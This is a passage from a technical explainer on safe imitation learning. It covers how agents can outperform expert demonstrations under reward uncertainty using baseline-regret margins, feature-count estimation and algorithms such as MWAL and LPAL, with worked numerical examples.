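# Minimising regret against expert demonstrations as an objective for safe imitation learning

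## Learning from demonstrations when the reward is unknown

In imitation learning, an agent learns a behaviour from recordings of a demonstrator, which may be a person or another control system. Engineers use it when showing a task is easier than writing down a numerical score for it. Most adults can drive through traffic, for example, but few could say how many seconds of delay are worth one hard brake. The recordings contain situations and actions, but not the score that the demonstrator was trying to raise.

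An agent that has to do well by that hidden score can guess the score and maximise its guess, but if the guess is wrong, this may lead to behaviour that the demonstrator would never have chosen. Minimising regret against the demonstrations is more cautious. The agent keeps every score it still considers plausible, compares itself with the demonstrator under each one, and looks for a behaviour that does at least as well as the demonstrator under all or nearly all of them. "Safe" here means only protected against having misread the goal. Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, warn that even their robust method does not guarantee safety, and that a system built on it can still make mistakes.

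### States, rewards and returns

The usual model of the agent's world is a Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states, a set of actions, a probability P(s′ | s, a) of landing in state s′ after taking action a in state s, and a distribution of starting states. It also has a reward function r(s, a), which gives a number for each action in each state, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the chances of the next state depend only on the present state and action. A policy π assigns a probability to each action in each state, and π_E stands for the demonstrator's policy. The return of a policy is its expected discounted total of rewards:

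ρ(π, r) = E[ r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + … ]

We can also compute the return from the policy's occupancy, u_π(s, a), which is the expected discounted number of times that the policy takes action a in state s. The return is the sum, over all states and actions, of the occupancy times the reward. (Some papers multiply occupancies by 1 − γ so that they add up to one.) This form separates what the agent does (u_π) from what that behaviour is worth (r), and the return is linear in each.

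A reward table with an entry for every state and action is too large to learn from a few demonstrations, so many papers describe situations by features and assume that the reward is a weighted sum of them, r(s, a) = w · φ(s, a). A policy's feature counts μ_π are the expected discounted totals of those features, and its return is w · μ_π. Two policies with equal feature counts therefore have equal returns whatever the weights. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) uses a linear reward to give an algorithm whose policy performs close to the expert under the expert's own reward, even though the algorithm may never recover that reward. Brown and colleagues argue that linearity is only a mild restriction, because the features can be complicated nonlinear functions of the state. However, no choice of weights helps if the demonstrator cared about something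 that none of the features records.

A robot must cross a tiled floor to an exit, where the episode ends. Each white tile gives a reward of −1 and each red tile gives −c, with a discount factor of γ = 0.9. The direct route crosses a white tile, a red tile and another white tile. Its discounted feature counts are 1 + 0.81 = 1.81 for white and 0.9 for red, so its return is −(1.81 + 0.9c). The detour crosses four white tiles, so its white count is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 = 3.439 and its return is −3.439. The detour is better exactly when c > 1.81.

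### Why many rewards fit the same demonstrations

Suppose the demonstrator walks round. If the demonstrator acts optimally, an observer can conclude only that red costs at least 1.81 times as much as white. Now suppose the robot starts from another corner, where the direct way is the same but the way round takes six white tiles, with a count of about 4.69. From there, the robot should go round only if c is above roughly 3.2. It should therefore cross the red tile if c = 2.5 and go round if c = 10, but the recording is consistent with both values. Brown and colleagues built one of their test environments on this pattern. The demonstration avoids the red cells, but because of where it starts, it does not determine the cost of red or, therefore, the right route from the opposite corner.

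More recordings from the second corner would help here, but other kinds of ambiguity remain however much data is collected. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes that a reward that is the same everywhere makes every behaviour optimal, including the demonstrator's. Multiplying a reward by a positive number also leaves the optimal choices unchanged. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, note that a solver that searches only for some reward consistent with the data may return the constant one, which cannot distinguish the demonstrator's behaviour from worse behaviour.

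How much ambiguity remains about the reward depends on what one assumes about the demonstrator. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, characterised this ambiguity exactly for several assumptions, given unlimited data. One common assumption is Boltzmann rationality, under which the demonstrator picks each action with a probability that grows exponentially with how good the action is, so large mistakes are rarer than small ones. If the noise level is known, the demonstrator's policy determines the reward up to two kinds of change. The first redistributes reward among an action's possible next states without changing the action's expected reward. The second is potential shaping, which assigns a number Φ(s) to each state and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward of every transition from s to s′. Along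 a trajectory, the added terms cancel in pairs and leave only −Φ(s₀), which the agent's choices cannot affect, so every policy's return changes by the same amount. Adding a constant to all rewards is a special case of potential shaping.

A perfectly optimal demonstrator reveals less about the reward than a noisy one. The noisy demonstrator's error rates show how much better one action is than another, whereas the optimal demonstrator's choices show only which actions are best, and only in the states it visits. In other states, the reward could take almost any value that does not make leaving the demonstrator's path better than staying on it.

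Ambiguity about the reward doesn't matter if every reward consistent with the demonstrations leads to the same decision. Skalse and colleagues note that an agent that only needs an optimal policy, in the environment where the demonstrations took place, can tolerate the ambiguity of most data sources. The ambiguity becomes a problem when the agent leaves that environment. For rewards that may depend on the next state, they prove that a learned reward can take any expected value for actions whose consequences differ between the training environment and the new one. The ambiguity is also a problem when there are few demonstrations and the agent meets a state that they do not cover.

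### Copying the actions or inferring the reward

Behavioural cloning does not infer a reward, so the ambiguity does not arise. It uses supervised learning on the recordings to predict the demonstrator's action from the state. Its known weakness is that a small early mistake can take the agent to states absent from the recordings, where it predicts less accurately and makes further mistakes. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) restates the classical bound: the shortfall in return is at most of the order of R·H·L, where R is the range of the total reward, H the number of steps and L the average rate of wrong predictions. If each step can earn up to 1, then R = H and the bound grows with the square of the task's length.

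DAgger, an algorithm from 2011, reduces this error by letting the learner act while an expert labels the right action in every state the learner reaches, so the expert must be available during training. Foster and colleagues found the case for DAgger weaker than researchers had believed. When the expert is deterministic and the policy shares its parameters across time steps and trains on the logarithmic loss, plain cloning already achieves an error bound that grows only linearly with episode length. The old quadratic penalty is therefore not a good general argument against cloning. A better argument here is that cloning aims to match the demonstrator, mistakes included, rather than to do at least as well, and it cannot recognise a policy that would be better by the demonstrator's own standards.

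Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward from the demonstrated behaviour and then computes a good policy for it. Ng and Russell, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), characterised the whole set of rewards for which a given policy is optimal, now often known as the feasible set. Researchers have disagreed ever since about how to use it. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, divide the approaches into three groups. Optimistic methods use an arbitrary reward from the set, pessimistic methods plan for the worst-case reward, and the rest use some kind of average.

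Bayesian IRL starts from a prior distribution over reward hypotheses and updates it on the demonstrations to obtain a posterior, which gives a probability for each candidate reward. The posterior represents how uncertain the agent should be about the reward. But Javed, Brown and colleagues (2021) observe in *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* that such methods have usually optimised the policy for either the mean reward or the single most probable one. This discards most of the information in the posterior.

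### The margin and its sign

To use the demonstrator as a floor, the agent needs a number for how far above or below the floor a policy stands. The margin is

margin(π, r) = ρ(π, r) − ρ(π_E, r)

with the same reward r in both terms. A positive margin means that the policy beats the demonstrator. Baseline regret is the negative of the margin, so a policy with a margin of +3 has a baseline regret of −3, and minimising baseline regret means maximising the margin. Usage in the literature is a mess on this point. Brown and colleagues and Javed and colleagues give the name "baseline regret" to the margin itself and then maximise it. Foster and colleagues subtract in the other order and minimise what they term rollout regret. The policies they favour are the same, but a reader who carries a formula from one paper to another without checking the sign will optimise for the worst possible imitator.

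Optimal regret measures the shortfall against the best possible policy for the reward in question, max ρ(π′, r) − ρ(π, r), where the maximum runs over all policies π′. It can never be negative. The two quantities differ by the demonstrator's own imperfection:

optimal regret of π = optimal regret of π_E + baseline regret of π

If the agent admits only rewards under which the demonstrator is optimal in this environment, the first term on the right is zero for all of them. No policy can then have a positive margin under any of these rewards, so copying the demonstrator is already optimal. The agent can improve on the demonstrator only if it allows for the demonstrator making mistakes. Boltzmann rationality allows for this, as does the approach of Kim and colleagues, who keep every reward under which each demonstrator falls short of the optimum by no more than a specified amount.

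Researchers in online learning use "regret" for the excess loss an agent accumulates while it learns. *Beyond-Expert Performance with Limited Demonstrations* (2025), for example, sums the excess loss of the learner's successive policies over T rounds and requires the sum to grow more slowly than T, so that the average excess shrinks towards zero. Baseline regret, as used here, evaluates a single finished policy instead.

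The phrase "baseline regret" also has another meaning in that literature. In *A Joint Imitation-Reinforcement Learning Framework for Reduced Baseline Regret*, Dey, Pendurkar and colleagues (2022) use a controller already in service, such as a city's traffic signals, as the baseline, and the learner should not fall far below it while exploring. The learner observes the reward. Their measure adds up the shortfall at each step and ignores any step on which the learner is ahead. If an agent gains 5 on the baseline at one step and loses 1 at the next, its margin is +4, leaving discounting aside, but its baseline regret by their definition is 1.

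### Four policies under two rewards

A small example shows the effect of comparing an agent with the demonstrator. After seeing the demonstrations, the agent has two reward hypotheses left, r1 with probability 0.9 and r2 with probability 0.1. It can choose among four policies, one of which copies the demonstrator.

| Policy | Return under r1, r2 | Mean return | Worst return | Margin under r1, r2 | Mean margin | Worst margin |
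|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrator | 10, 2 | 9.2 | 2 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shortcut | 20, −1 | **17.9** | −1 | +10, −3 | **+8.7** | −3 |
| Cautious | 4, 3 | 3.9 | **3** | −6, +1 | −5.3 | −6 |
| Refined | 11, 2.5 | 10.15 | 2.5 | +1, +0.5 | +0.95 | **+0.5** |

An agent that maximises mean return takes the shortcut, which has a mean return of 17.9 but one chance in ten of doing worse than the demonstrator. An agent that maximises the worst return picks the cautious policy, which guarantees a return of at least 3. This policy does better than the demonstrator by 1 under the unlikely hypothesis, but worse by 6 under the likely one. An agent that maximises the worst margin over the demonstrator picks the refined policy, the only one of the four that beats the demonstrator under both rewards. Copying the demonstrator always gives a margin of zero, so an agent that can copy never has to accept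 a negative worst-case margin.

The mean-margin column ranks the policies in the same order as the mean-return column, and this is no accident of the numbers. Write E for the average over hypotheses. Then

E[ρ(π, R) − ρ(π_E, R)] = E[ρ(π, R)] − E[ρ(π_E, R)]

and the last term, 9.2 in the example, does not depend on the learner's policy. Subtracting it lowers every score by 9.2 and moves no policy past another. The same cancellation applies to optimal regret, since the best achievable return for each reward does not depend on the learner's choice either. Lazzati and Metelli make this remark for a single known reward, and averaging preserves it. An agent that cares only about the average can therefore leave the demonstrator's return out of its objective. It needs the demonstrations only to work out which rewards are plausible.

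A minimum does not split in this way. The cautious policy has its worst return under r2 but its worst margin under r1, because every policy in the example, including the demonstrator's, does badly under r2. Subtracting the baseline therefore changes which hypothesis counts as the worst case. It can do the same for criteria between the average and the minimum, such as conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average over the worst few per cent of the probability. Even with these risk-sensitive criteria, the subtraction would not change the choice of policy if the demonstrator's return were the same under r1 and r2, because it would then shift every score equally.

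The ambiguity of rewards gives an agent that guards against bad cases another reason to prefer margins. Adding a constant to r2 for every state and action, large enough to raise each return by 10, produces a reward that no demonstration can distinguish from the original. Yet the four worst returns become 10, 9, 4 and 11, and the agent that maximises worst return switches from the cautious policy to the refined one. Its earlier choice therefore depended on the arbitrary zero point of r2. The margins do not change, because the constant appears in both terms. Multiplying r2 by ten, however, makes every margin under r2 ten times larger without changing its sign, so the size of a worst-case margin is meaningful only after the agent has fixed a common scale for its hypotheses.

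## Estimating how well the demonstrator performs

The margin contains the demonstrator's return, ρ(π_E, r). The agent has recordings of what the demonstrator did but no access to π_E, so it must estimate this return under every reward hypothesis. If the estimate is too low, a policy that appears to beat the demonstrator may actually do worse, and if it is too high, there may be no policy that can match the estimate.

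### Averaging the recordings

When the reward is linear in the features, the agent can do most of the work before it considers any particular reward. For each of m recorded trajectories it adds up the features along the way, discounting later steps, and then it averages the m totals:

μ̂_E = (1/m) Σᵢ Σₜ γᵗ φ(sᵢₜ, aᵢₜ)

Here sᵢₜ and aᵢₜ are the state and action at step t of recording i, and μ̂_E is the estimate of the demonstrator's true feature counts, μ_E. The estimated return under weights w is w · μ̂_E. Javed and colleagues point out that the agent needs to compute μ̂_E only once, after which estimating the return under each further reward hypothesis takes one dot product.

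If there are two recordings of the robot on the tiled floor, one of the detour and one of the direct route, averaging their discounted tile counts gives a μ̂_E of about 2.62 white and 0.45 red. With a reward of −2.5 for each red tile, the demonstrator's estimated return is −(2.62 + 0.45 × 2.5), or about −3.75. With a reward of −10 for each red tile, the estimate is −7.12.

The agent could instead estimate how often the demonstrator takes each action in each state, which would work for any reward. Brown and colleagues advise against this because a few demonstrations are not enough to estimate so many frequencies accurately, and there are usually far fewer features than state-action pairs.

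### Fitting a policy first

Another way to get a baseline is to fit a policy to the recordings by behavioural cloning and then compute that policy's feature counts with a model of the environment. These counts describe the clone rather than the demonstrator, so they include any drift into states that the recordings do not cover. The plain average avoids this error because the recordings contain only states that the demonstrator reached.

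Abbeel and Ng compared the two ideas on grids of 128 by 128 cells, where each move had a 30% chance of failing. Their algorithm matched μ̂_E, while a simple mimic repeated the expert's action in any cell it had seen before and moved at random elsewhere. The feature-matching policy came close to the expert's return after a few recordings, but the mimic needed far more. The test was hard for the mimic, however, because it had to learn an action for each of more than 16,000 cells separately, while the other method had 64 features to estimate. Two cloned policies that treated each region of the grid as a unit did better than the mimic when there were few recordings, but they were too simple to reach the expert's return.

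*Imitation Learning as Return Distribution Matching* (2025) gives a theoretical version of the same contrast, for an agent that knows the reward and the transition probabilities. One of its algorithms estimates the distribution of the expert's returns directly from the recordings. The number of recordings it needs does not depend on the number of states or actions, whereas the number its cloning counterpart needs grows with both. Each recording supplies one return, or one feature total, however large the environment is.

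Still, the plain average wastes information when the agent knows the transition probabilities. If the demonstrator always takes the same action in some state, the agent can calculate that action's expected outcome instead of estimating it from the recordings. *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* (2021) makes this criticism and recommends the estimator behind MIMIC-MD, an algorithm from *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020). MIMIC-MD copies a deterministic expert wherever the recordings show what the expert does, and uses recorded frequencies only for trajectories that leave those states. *Imitation Learning in Discounted Linear MDPs without exploration assumptions* (2024) adapts the estimator to feature counts and gives an example in which the number of recordings needed grows with 1/ε, where ε is the tolerated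 error. Under the usual guarantee for the plain average, that number grows with 1/ε².

### How many demonstrations the average needs

Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the average of independent numbers is likely to stray from its expected value when each number lies in a fixed range. If a feature lies between 0 and 1, its discounted total over one recording lies between 0 and B = 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ). For m independent recordings and a single feature j,

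P(|μ̂_j − μ_j| > ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2mε²/B²)

With k features, the chance that at least one of them is off by more than ε is at most k times as large. Setting that chance to δ and solving for m gives

m ≥ B² ln(2k/δ) / (2ε²)

With a discount of 0.95, B is 20. Estimating the counts for ten features to within 1 each, with 95% confidence, takes 400 × ln(400) / 2, or about 1,200 demonstrations. A hundred features would take only about 1,660, but halving the error for ten features would take about 4,800. Ten demonstrations guarantee only that no count is off by more than 11, which is over half the range.

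With these numbers, Abbeel and Ng's theorem needs more demonstrations, about 48,000, to guarantee a policy within 1 of the expert's return. The number is higher because they control the Euclidean distance between the two lists of counts, which multiplies the requirement by the number of features, k, and because they reserve half of the permitted error for the learning algorithm. Syed and Schapire, in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* (2007), removed the factor of k by controlling the largest error in any one feature, as in the calculation above.

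All these figures allow for the widest possible spread, in which a feature's total is 0 in half of the recordings and 20 in the rest. Real demonstrators are usually more consistent. If the standard deviation of each total were 2, about 32 demonstrations would be enough under a normal approximation. But an agent that relies on the observed spread can miss rare events. If a collision occurs in one drive out of 200, then 30 recordings have an 86% chance of containing none, and in that case μ̂_E will put the demonstrator's collision rate at zero.

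The formula also counts whole recordings, not time steps. In their driving experiment, Abbeel and Ng estimated the driver's counts from a single two-minute recording of 1,200 steps. Consecutive steps resemble each other, so this is much weaker evidence than 1,200 separate drives. Judged by eye, the learned policies reproduced all five driving styles, but the experiment had no true reward for measuring how far they fell short.

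### From feature counts to the margin

An error in the counts matters only through the weights. If the absolute values of the weights add up to at most 1 (an L1 norm of at most 1), then

|w · μ̂_E − w · μ_E| ≤ ‖w‖₁ · maxⱼ |μ̂_j − μ_j| ≤ ε

so the estimated margin of every policy is within ε of the true one, under every such reward at once. With 1,200 demonstrations and ε = 1, an estimated margin of +1 or more shows at 95% confidence that the policy does at least as well as the demonstrator. An estimated margin of +0.4 does not. The limit is also tight, since a reward that puts all its weight on the worst-estimated feature turns the whole error in that count into an error in the margin.

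Under a given reward, an error in estimating the demonstrator's performance shifts every policy's margin over the demonstrator by the same amount. Like the baseline itself, the error can therefore change which policy an agent chooses only if the agent guards against bad cases.

Brown and colleagues scale the weights so that their squares add up to 1. With ten features, the absolute values can then add up to as much as √10, or about 3.2, which increases the possible error in the margin by the same factor. More demonstrations cannot reduce the error from approximating the reward as linear. If the true reward differs from its linear approximation by up to e at each step, the learner's and demonstrator's returns can each be off by up to e/(1 − γ), so the margin can be off by up to 40e at a discount of 0.95.

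Brown and Niekum (2017), in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, tested how useful such guarantees are. They generated 200 random grids with eight kinds of terrain and a discount of 0.9, and used Syed and Schapire's formula to derive an upper limit on how much a learned policy could lose. The limit averaged 142.6 after one demonstration and 47.5 after nine. Neither limit is informative, because no policy in such a grid can lose more than 10. Their own method, which samples rewards from a Bayesian posterior, gave a limit of 0.94 after one demonstration. The older formula would need 23,146 demonstrations to match it.

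The older limit, however, covers every reward of the permitted size, while the Bayesian one covers 95% of the posterior and so depends on having the right model of the demonstrator's mistakes. The Bayesian limit also measures the shortfall against the best policy for each sampled reward, without using μ̂_E, so it does not make the demonstrator's estimated counts any more accurate.

### Several demonstrators and unfinished recordings

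With several demonstrators, the simplest choice is to pool their recordings. The average then describes someone who chooses a demonstrator at random at the start of each episode and follows that demonstrator's policy to the end. Abbeel and Ng mix learned policies in this way. An agent that follows π₁ with probability p and otherwise π₂ has feature counts of pμ₁ + (1 − p)μ₂. A learner that could match each demonstrator separately can therefore match the pooled average too. Pooling gives the most influence to whoever made the most recordings, which the designer can correct by averaging each person's recordings first and then averaging across people.

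A learner may be unable to match the best demonstrator under every possible reward, because which demonstrator is best depends on the reward. Suppose one demonstrator always crosses the red tile and another always walks round it. If the penalty for crossing is 1, the first does better, with a return of −2.71 against −3.44. If the penalty is 10, the second does better, with −3.44 against −10.81. A learner limited to these two routes would have to cross every time to match the better demonstrator under the first reward, and never cross to match the better one under the second. No policy does both, so the learner's worst-case margin is negative under every policy.

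A designer can avoid this by naming one demonstrator as the baseline in advance. Choosing the demonstrator with the highest estimated return, or keeping only one person's best runs, tends to favour lucky recordings and set the baseline too high. A poor demonstrator makes the baseline easy to beat. Recordings left out of the baseline can still help to infer the reward. For example, Javed and colleagues learned a posterior from human preferences between better and worse demonstrations.

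A recording is complete if it ends when the robot reaches the exit. If it stops after H steps while the episode is still running, each count is missing up to γᴴ/(1 − γ). With a discount factor of γ = 0.95, this bound falls below 1 after 59 steps and below 0.1 after 104.

More recordings of the same length do not reduce the error, and for features that are never negative the error always makes the count too low. Suppose a car earns 1 for every step on the road. A demonstrator who never leaves it has a count of 20, but a 50-step recording gives only 18.46. If the agent calculates the learner's return without a cut-off, a learner that drives identically appears to be ahead by 1.54. The obvious remedy is to cut off both returns at the same step. Javed and colleagues use a finite horizon for both the learner and the demonstrator. Fragments from the middle of a task do not belong in the average,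 although Brown and Niekum note that Bayesian IRL can learn from them, even from disconnected pairs of states and actions.

### A baseline the learner can reach

Copying the demonstrator guarantees a margin of zero only if the baseline is attainable, meaning that some policy, run from the learner's own distribution of starting states, has the feature counts that the agent subtracts. Syed and Schapire prove that the best worst-case margin is at least zero when the agent uses the true μ_E and the expert acted in the same environment. For any one reward, an optimal policy does at least as well as the expert. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, a single random mixture of policies can then do at least as well as the expert under all the rewards.

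In practice the agent subtracts the estimate μ̂_E, and noise alone can make this estimate impossible for any policy to match. Suppose wind blows the robot to a left or right exit with equal probability, whatever it does. If two out of three recordings end on the left, the demonstrator's estimated average in μ̂_E is 0.67 left exits per episode, but every policy's true average is 0.5. Under a reward of 1 for leaving on the left, every policy, including the demonstrator's own, has an estimated margin of −0.17.

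Different starting states have a similar effect. Suppose the demonstrator walks round the red tile from the first corner of the tiled floor, for a return of −3.44, and the learner starts from the second corner, where the way round is longer. If the penalty for red is 10, the learner's best return is −4.69 and its margin is −1.25, even though the demonstrator could have done no better from there. If the corners were swapped, the learner would get a margin of +1.25 just for copying the detour, which could hide a real loss. The linear program of Brown and colleagues constrains the learner to its own starting distribution but subtracts μ̂_E as a fixed quantity, so the user has to make sure that the demonstrator's starting distribution matches the learner's. A demonstrator who sees more than the agent does, such as a driver who hears a siren, can also achieve counts that the learner cannot.

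Noise alone can lower the margin by only a limited amount. If μ_E is attainable and every count in μ̂_E is within ε of the truth, a policy that copies the demonstrator has an estimated margin of at least −ε under every reward with an L1 norm of at most 1. The policy with the best estimated worst case does at least as well, and its true margin is at most ε below its estimated margin, so the true margin is at least −2ε. In the earlier example, at 95% confidence, 1,200 demonstrations are enough to ensure a margin of at least −2, and about 4,800 are needed to ensure at least −1.

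More recordings from the wrong starting states do not help. If the recordings cover all of the learner's starting states but in the wrong proportions, the agent can average them separately for each state and weight the averages by its own starting probabilities. If a state has no recordings, the agent needs new demonstrations or a different baseline. Brown and Niekum use the optimal policy for each reward, starting from the learner's starting states, as the baseline. This requires no demonstrator counts, but the floor of zero no longer holds, because one policy is seldom optimal under every reward.

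Cloning is useful here because the learner could run the cloned policy itself. The clone's counts from the learner's own starting states are therefore attainable, provided the learner has an accurate model of the environment. The same condition matters in safe policy improvement, where an estimated baseline can mislead in the same way. With an accurate model, the learner can always secure a margin of zero or better against the clone, although the clone may be worse than the demonstrator.

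## Guarding against the worst reward in a set

The most cautious way to use the margin is to fix a set R of reward functions, score each policy by its lowest margin over that set, and take the policy with the highest score:

v* = max over π, min over r in R, of [ ρ(π, r) − ρ(π_E, r) ]

This requires deciding which rewards belong in R, but not assigning them probabilities. The chosen policy guarantees an improvement of at least v* over the demonstrator under every reward in R.

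### Why the solution is no worse than the demonstrator

*Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming* (Syed, Bowling and Schapire, 2008) gives a very short proof that if the learner can copy the demonstrator and the true reward is in R, the learner does at least as well as the demonstrator without knowing which reward in R is the true one. Copying the demonstrator gives a margin of zero, so v* is at least zero. The chosen policy's margin under the true reward is at least the lowest margin over R, which is v*.

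Adding rewards to R makes it more likely that the set contains the true one, but it can only lower v*. To see how far, note that the margin is linear in the reward, so R can include all weighted averages of its members without changing any policy's lowest margin. For a closed and bounded set of this kind, von Neumann's minimax theorem allows the maximum and minimum to change places:

v* = min over r in R, max over π, of [ ρ(π, r) − ρ(π_E, r) ]

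The inner maximum is the demonstrator's optimal regret under r, so v* is the demonstrator's smallest optimal regret across the rewards in R. If the demonstrator is optimal under at least one of these rewards, v* is zero. Otherwise, v* is positive and grows with the demonstrator's mistakes. Syed and Schapire had already shown that v* can be large when the demonstrator is poor, and Syed and colleagues describe this as insurance against bad experts.

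### Matching feature counts

The idea began as something simpler than a game. Abbeel and Ng looked for a policy whose feature counts are close to the demonstrator's. If the weights w have a Euclidean length of at most 1, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

|w · μ_π − w · μ_E| ≤ ‖w‖₂ ‖μ_π − μ_E‖₂ ≤ ‖μ_π − μ_E‖₂

so a policy whose counts are within ε of the demonstrator's also has a return within ε, whatever the weights. The demonstrator doesn't have to be optimal for this to hold.

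Their algorithm builds a list of policies, starting with an arbitrary one. At each step it finds the weights under which the demonstrator beats every policy on the list by the largest amount t. If t is at most ε, the algorithm stops. Otherwise it computes the optimal policy for those weights, adds it to the list and repeats. When it stops, for any choice of weights, some policy on the list comes within ε of the demonstrator, but which one depends on the weights. The designer can inspect the list and pick a policy by hand, or the agent can find the weighted average of the listed counts that lies closest to μ_E and mix the policies in the same proportions.

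Syed and Schapire objected that this guarantee keeps the learner's performance close to the demonstrator's even when the demonstrator does badly. This is because feature matching is the worst-case margin problem for a set that contains the opposite of every reward in it. If R contains all weights of length at most 1, the lowest margin of a policy is −‖μ_π − μ_E‖₂, which the opponent reaches with weights that point from the learner's counts towards the demonstrator's.

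### Why the signs of the features matter

If R contains both r and −r, any gain under one is an equal loss under the other, so no policy can have a lowest margin above zero. Copying the expert gives a margin of zero under every reward, so it is optimal for any such set, whether or not the rewards are linear. When the set contains all linear rewards whose weights have absolute values summing to at most 1, the lowest margin is −‖μ_π − μ_E‖∞, or minus the largest gap in any single feature.

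Suppose the demonstrator's feature counts are (2, 1) and the learner's are (3, 1.5), so the learner has 1 more of the first feature and 0.5 more of the second. If the weights can have either sign, then in the worst case the first feature has a weight of −1, and the learner scores 1 less than the demonstrator. If the designer knows that more of each feature is better, the weights are non-negative and can be scaled to add up to 1. In the worst case, all the weight is then on the second feature, and the learner still scores 0.5 more than the demonstrator.

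Syed and Schapire use non-negative weights of this kind, so v* is positive exactly when some policy or mixture of policies beats the demonstrator on every feature. If the designer is unsure whether a feature should raise or lower the reward, they advise including both the feature and its negative. A single such pair reduces v* to zero, because the learner must match the demonstrator exactly on that feature to avoid a loss, although it may still do better on the others.

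Knowing the signs is one case of a more general kind of prior knowledge. Syed and colleagues let R consist of the weighted averages of k basis rewards. With k = 1, the reward is known and the problem is ordinary planning. At the other extreme, each state-action pair has its own basis reward, which is 1 for that pair and 0 elsewhere. The weights are still non-negative, but this no longer helps, because every policy's occupancies sum to 1/(1 − γ), so a policy that takes one action more often must take others less often. Again v* is zero, and only a policy with exactly the demonstrator's occupancies reaches it.

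### Solving the game with multiplicative weights

Syed and Schapire treat the problem as a zero-sum game between a learner who picks a policy and an opponent who picks the weights. The textbook solution is a linear program over the table of payoffs, but that table has a column for every deterministic policy. A task with 20 states and four actions already has about a trillion of them. Their algorithm, MWAL (multiplicative weights for apprenticeship learning), avoids writing the table down. It starts with equal weights on the k features and repeats three steps for T rounds:

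1. Compute the best policy for the current weights.
2. Compute that policy's feature counts and subtract the demonstrator's, which gives a margin mᵢ for each feature i.
3. Multiply each weight by β to the power mᵢ, where β is a number slightly below 1, and rescale the weights so that they add up to 1.

At the end, the agent draws one of the T policies at random for each episode. The third step lowers the weight of features on which the latest policy is ahead and raises the weight of those on which it is behind, so later policies have to make up the deficit. (The original version first rescales the margins to lie between 0 and 1, and sets β to 1/(1 + √(2 ln k / T)).)

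Suppose the demonstrator's counts are again (2, 1), and the learner can also choose policy A, with counts (4, 0.5), or policy B, with counts (1.5, 3). The margins over the demonstrator are +2 and −0.5 for A, and −0.5 and +2 for B. Take β = 0.8. In the first round the weights are equal, so A and B tie at 0.75, and the algorithm picks A. The weights become 0.36 and 0.64. In the second round A scores 0.41 and B scores 1.09, so the algorithm picks B, which returns the weights to one half each. An even mixture of A and B beats the demonstrator by 0.75 on both features, whereas neither policy alone is guaranteed to match the demonstrator, because each falls 0.5 short on one feature.

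The proof that this works in general rests on two facts. In each round, the best policy for the current weights has a weighted margin of at least v*, because v* is the lowest value that the opponent can force even when the learner moves second. And the multiplicative update keeps the average of these weighted margins close to the smallest average margin on any one feature:

average over t of wₜ · mₜ ≤ minᵢ (average over t of mₜ,ᵢ) + error

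The left side is at least v*, and the minimum on the right is the mixture's worst margin, so the worst margin is at least v* minus the error. The error shrinks like √(ln k / T)/(1 − γ).

With ten features and a discount of 0.95, Syed and Schapire's theorem guarantees that about 37,000 rounds are enough to bring the learner within 1 of the demonstrator's return plus v*, given enough demonstrations and exact planning. Increasing the number of features to a hundred would double the number of rounds, while under Abbeel and Ng's bound the number would grow about fourteenfold. Under any given reward, at least one policy in the mixture meets the guarantee by itself, but the agent cannot tell which without knowing the reward.

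### Beating a bad driver

Syed and Schapire compared MWAL with a version of feature matching in a simulated car on a three-lane highway. The features encoded that speed is good and that collisions and leaving the road are bad. One demonstrator always drove at top speed, ignored other cars and had 1.1 collisions per second. Feature matching reproduced that rate, while MWAL drove just as fast with 0.5 collisions per second. Another demonstrator drove slowly and tried to hit other cars and leave the road. It had 2.23 collisions and 8 departures from the road per second. Feature matching copied this behaviour, while MWAL drove at medium speed without hitting other cars or leaving the road.

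The result with the fast driver is better than the guarantee can explain. That driver already had the highest possible speed and never left the road, so no policy could beat it on every feature, and v* was zero. An exact copy of the driver would have been just as good by the worst-case criterion. In *Reinforcement Learning Without Rewards*, Syed (2010) offers a reason for such improvements. He proves that, under certain technical conditions, the multiplicative-weights method finds solutions that also exploit the opponent's weaknesses, a property called lexicographic optimality.

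The second result counts as a success only because the designer's signs, rather than the driver's aims, define good driving. The bad driver was trying to crash, so by the driver's own standards the learned policy is much worse than the demonstrations. The driver's reward lies outside R, so the guarantee doesn't apply to it. Someone who wants the learner to serve the demonstrator's goals has to choose signs that match those goals.

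### Replacing the rounds with one linear program

Syed and colleagues later found a more direct method, LPAL (linear programming apprenticeship learning). Its variables are a bound B and an occupancy x(s, a) for each state and action:

maximise B, subject to B ≤ Σ Rᵢ(s, a) x(s, a) − V̂ᵢ for every basis reward Rᵢ

Here V̂ᵢ is the demonstrator's estimated return under Rᵢ. The occupancies must also be non-negative, and the discounted visits to each state must equal its starting probability plus γ times the flow into it from all states, including itself. These constraints ensure that some policy has the occupancies x. That policy takes action a in state s with probability x(s, a) divided by the sum of x(s, a′) over all actions a′.

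In their experiments, the program ran up to a hundred times faster than MWAL. It also returns one policy instead of a random mixture of thousands. The same method converts any existing mixture into a single policy with the same return, by averaging the occupancies and then normalising them. Averaging the action probabilities directly would give the wrong answer, because the policies visit the states at different rates.

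MWAL keeps an advantage in large environments. The linear program needs an explicit model of the environment and a variable for every state-action pair. Syed points out that MWAL can use almost any reinforcement learning algorithm for its planning step.

### Adversarial imitation

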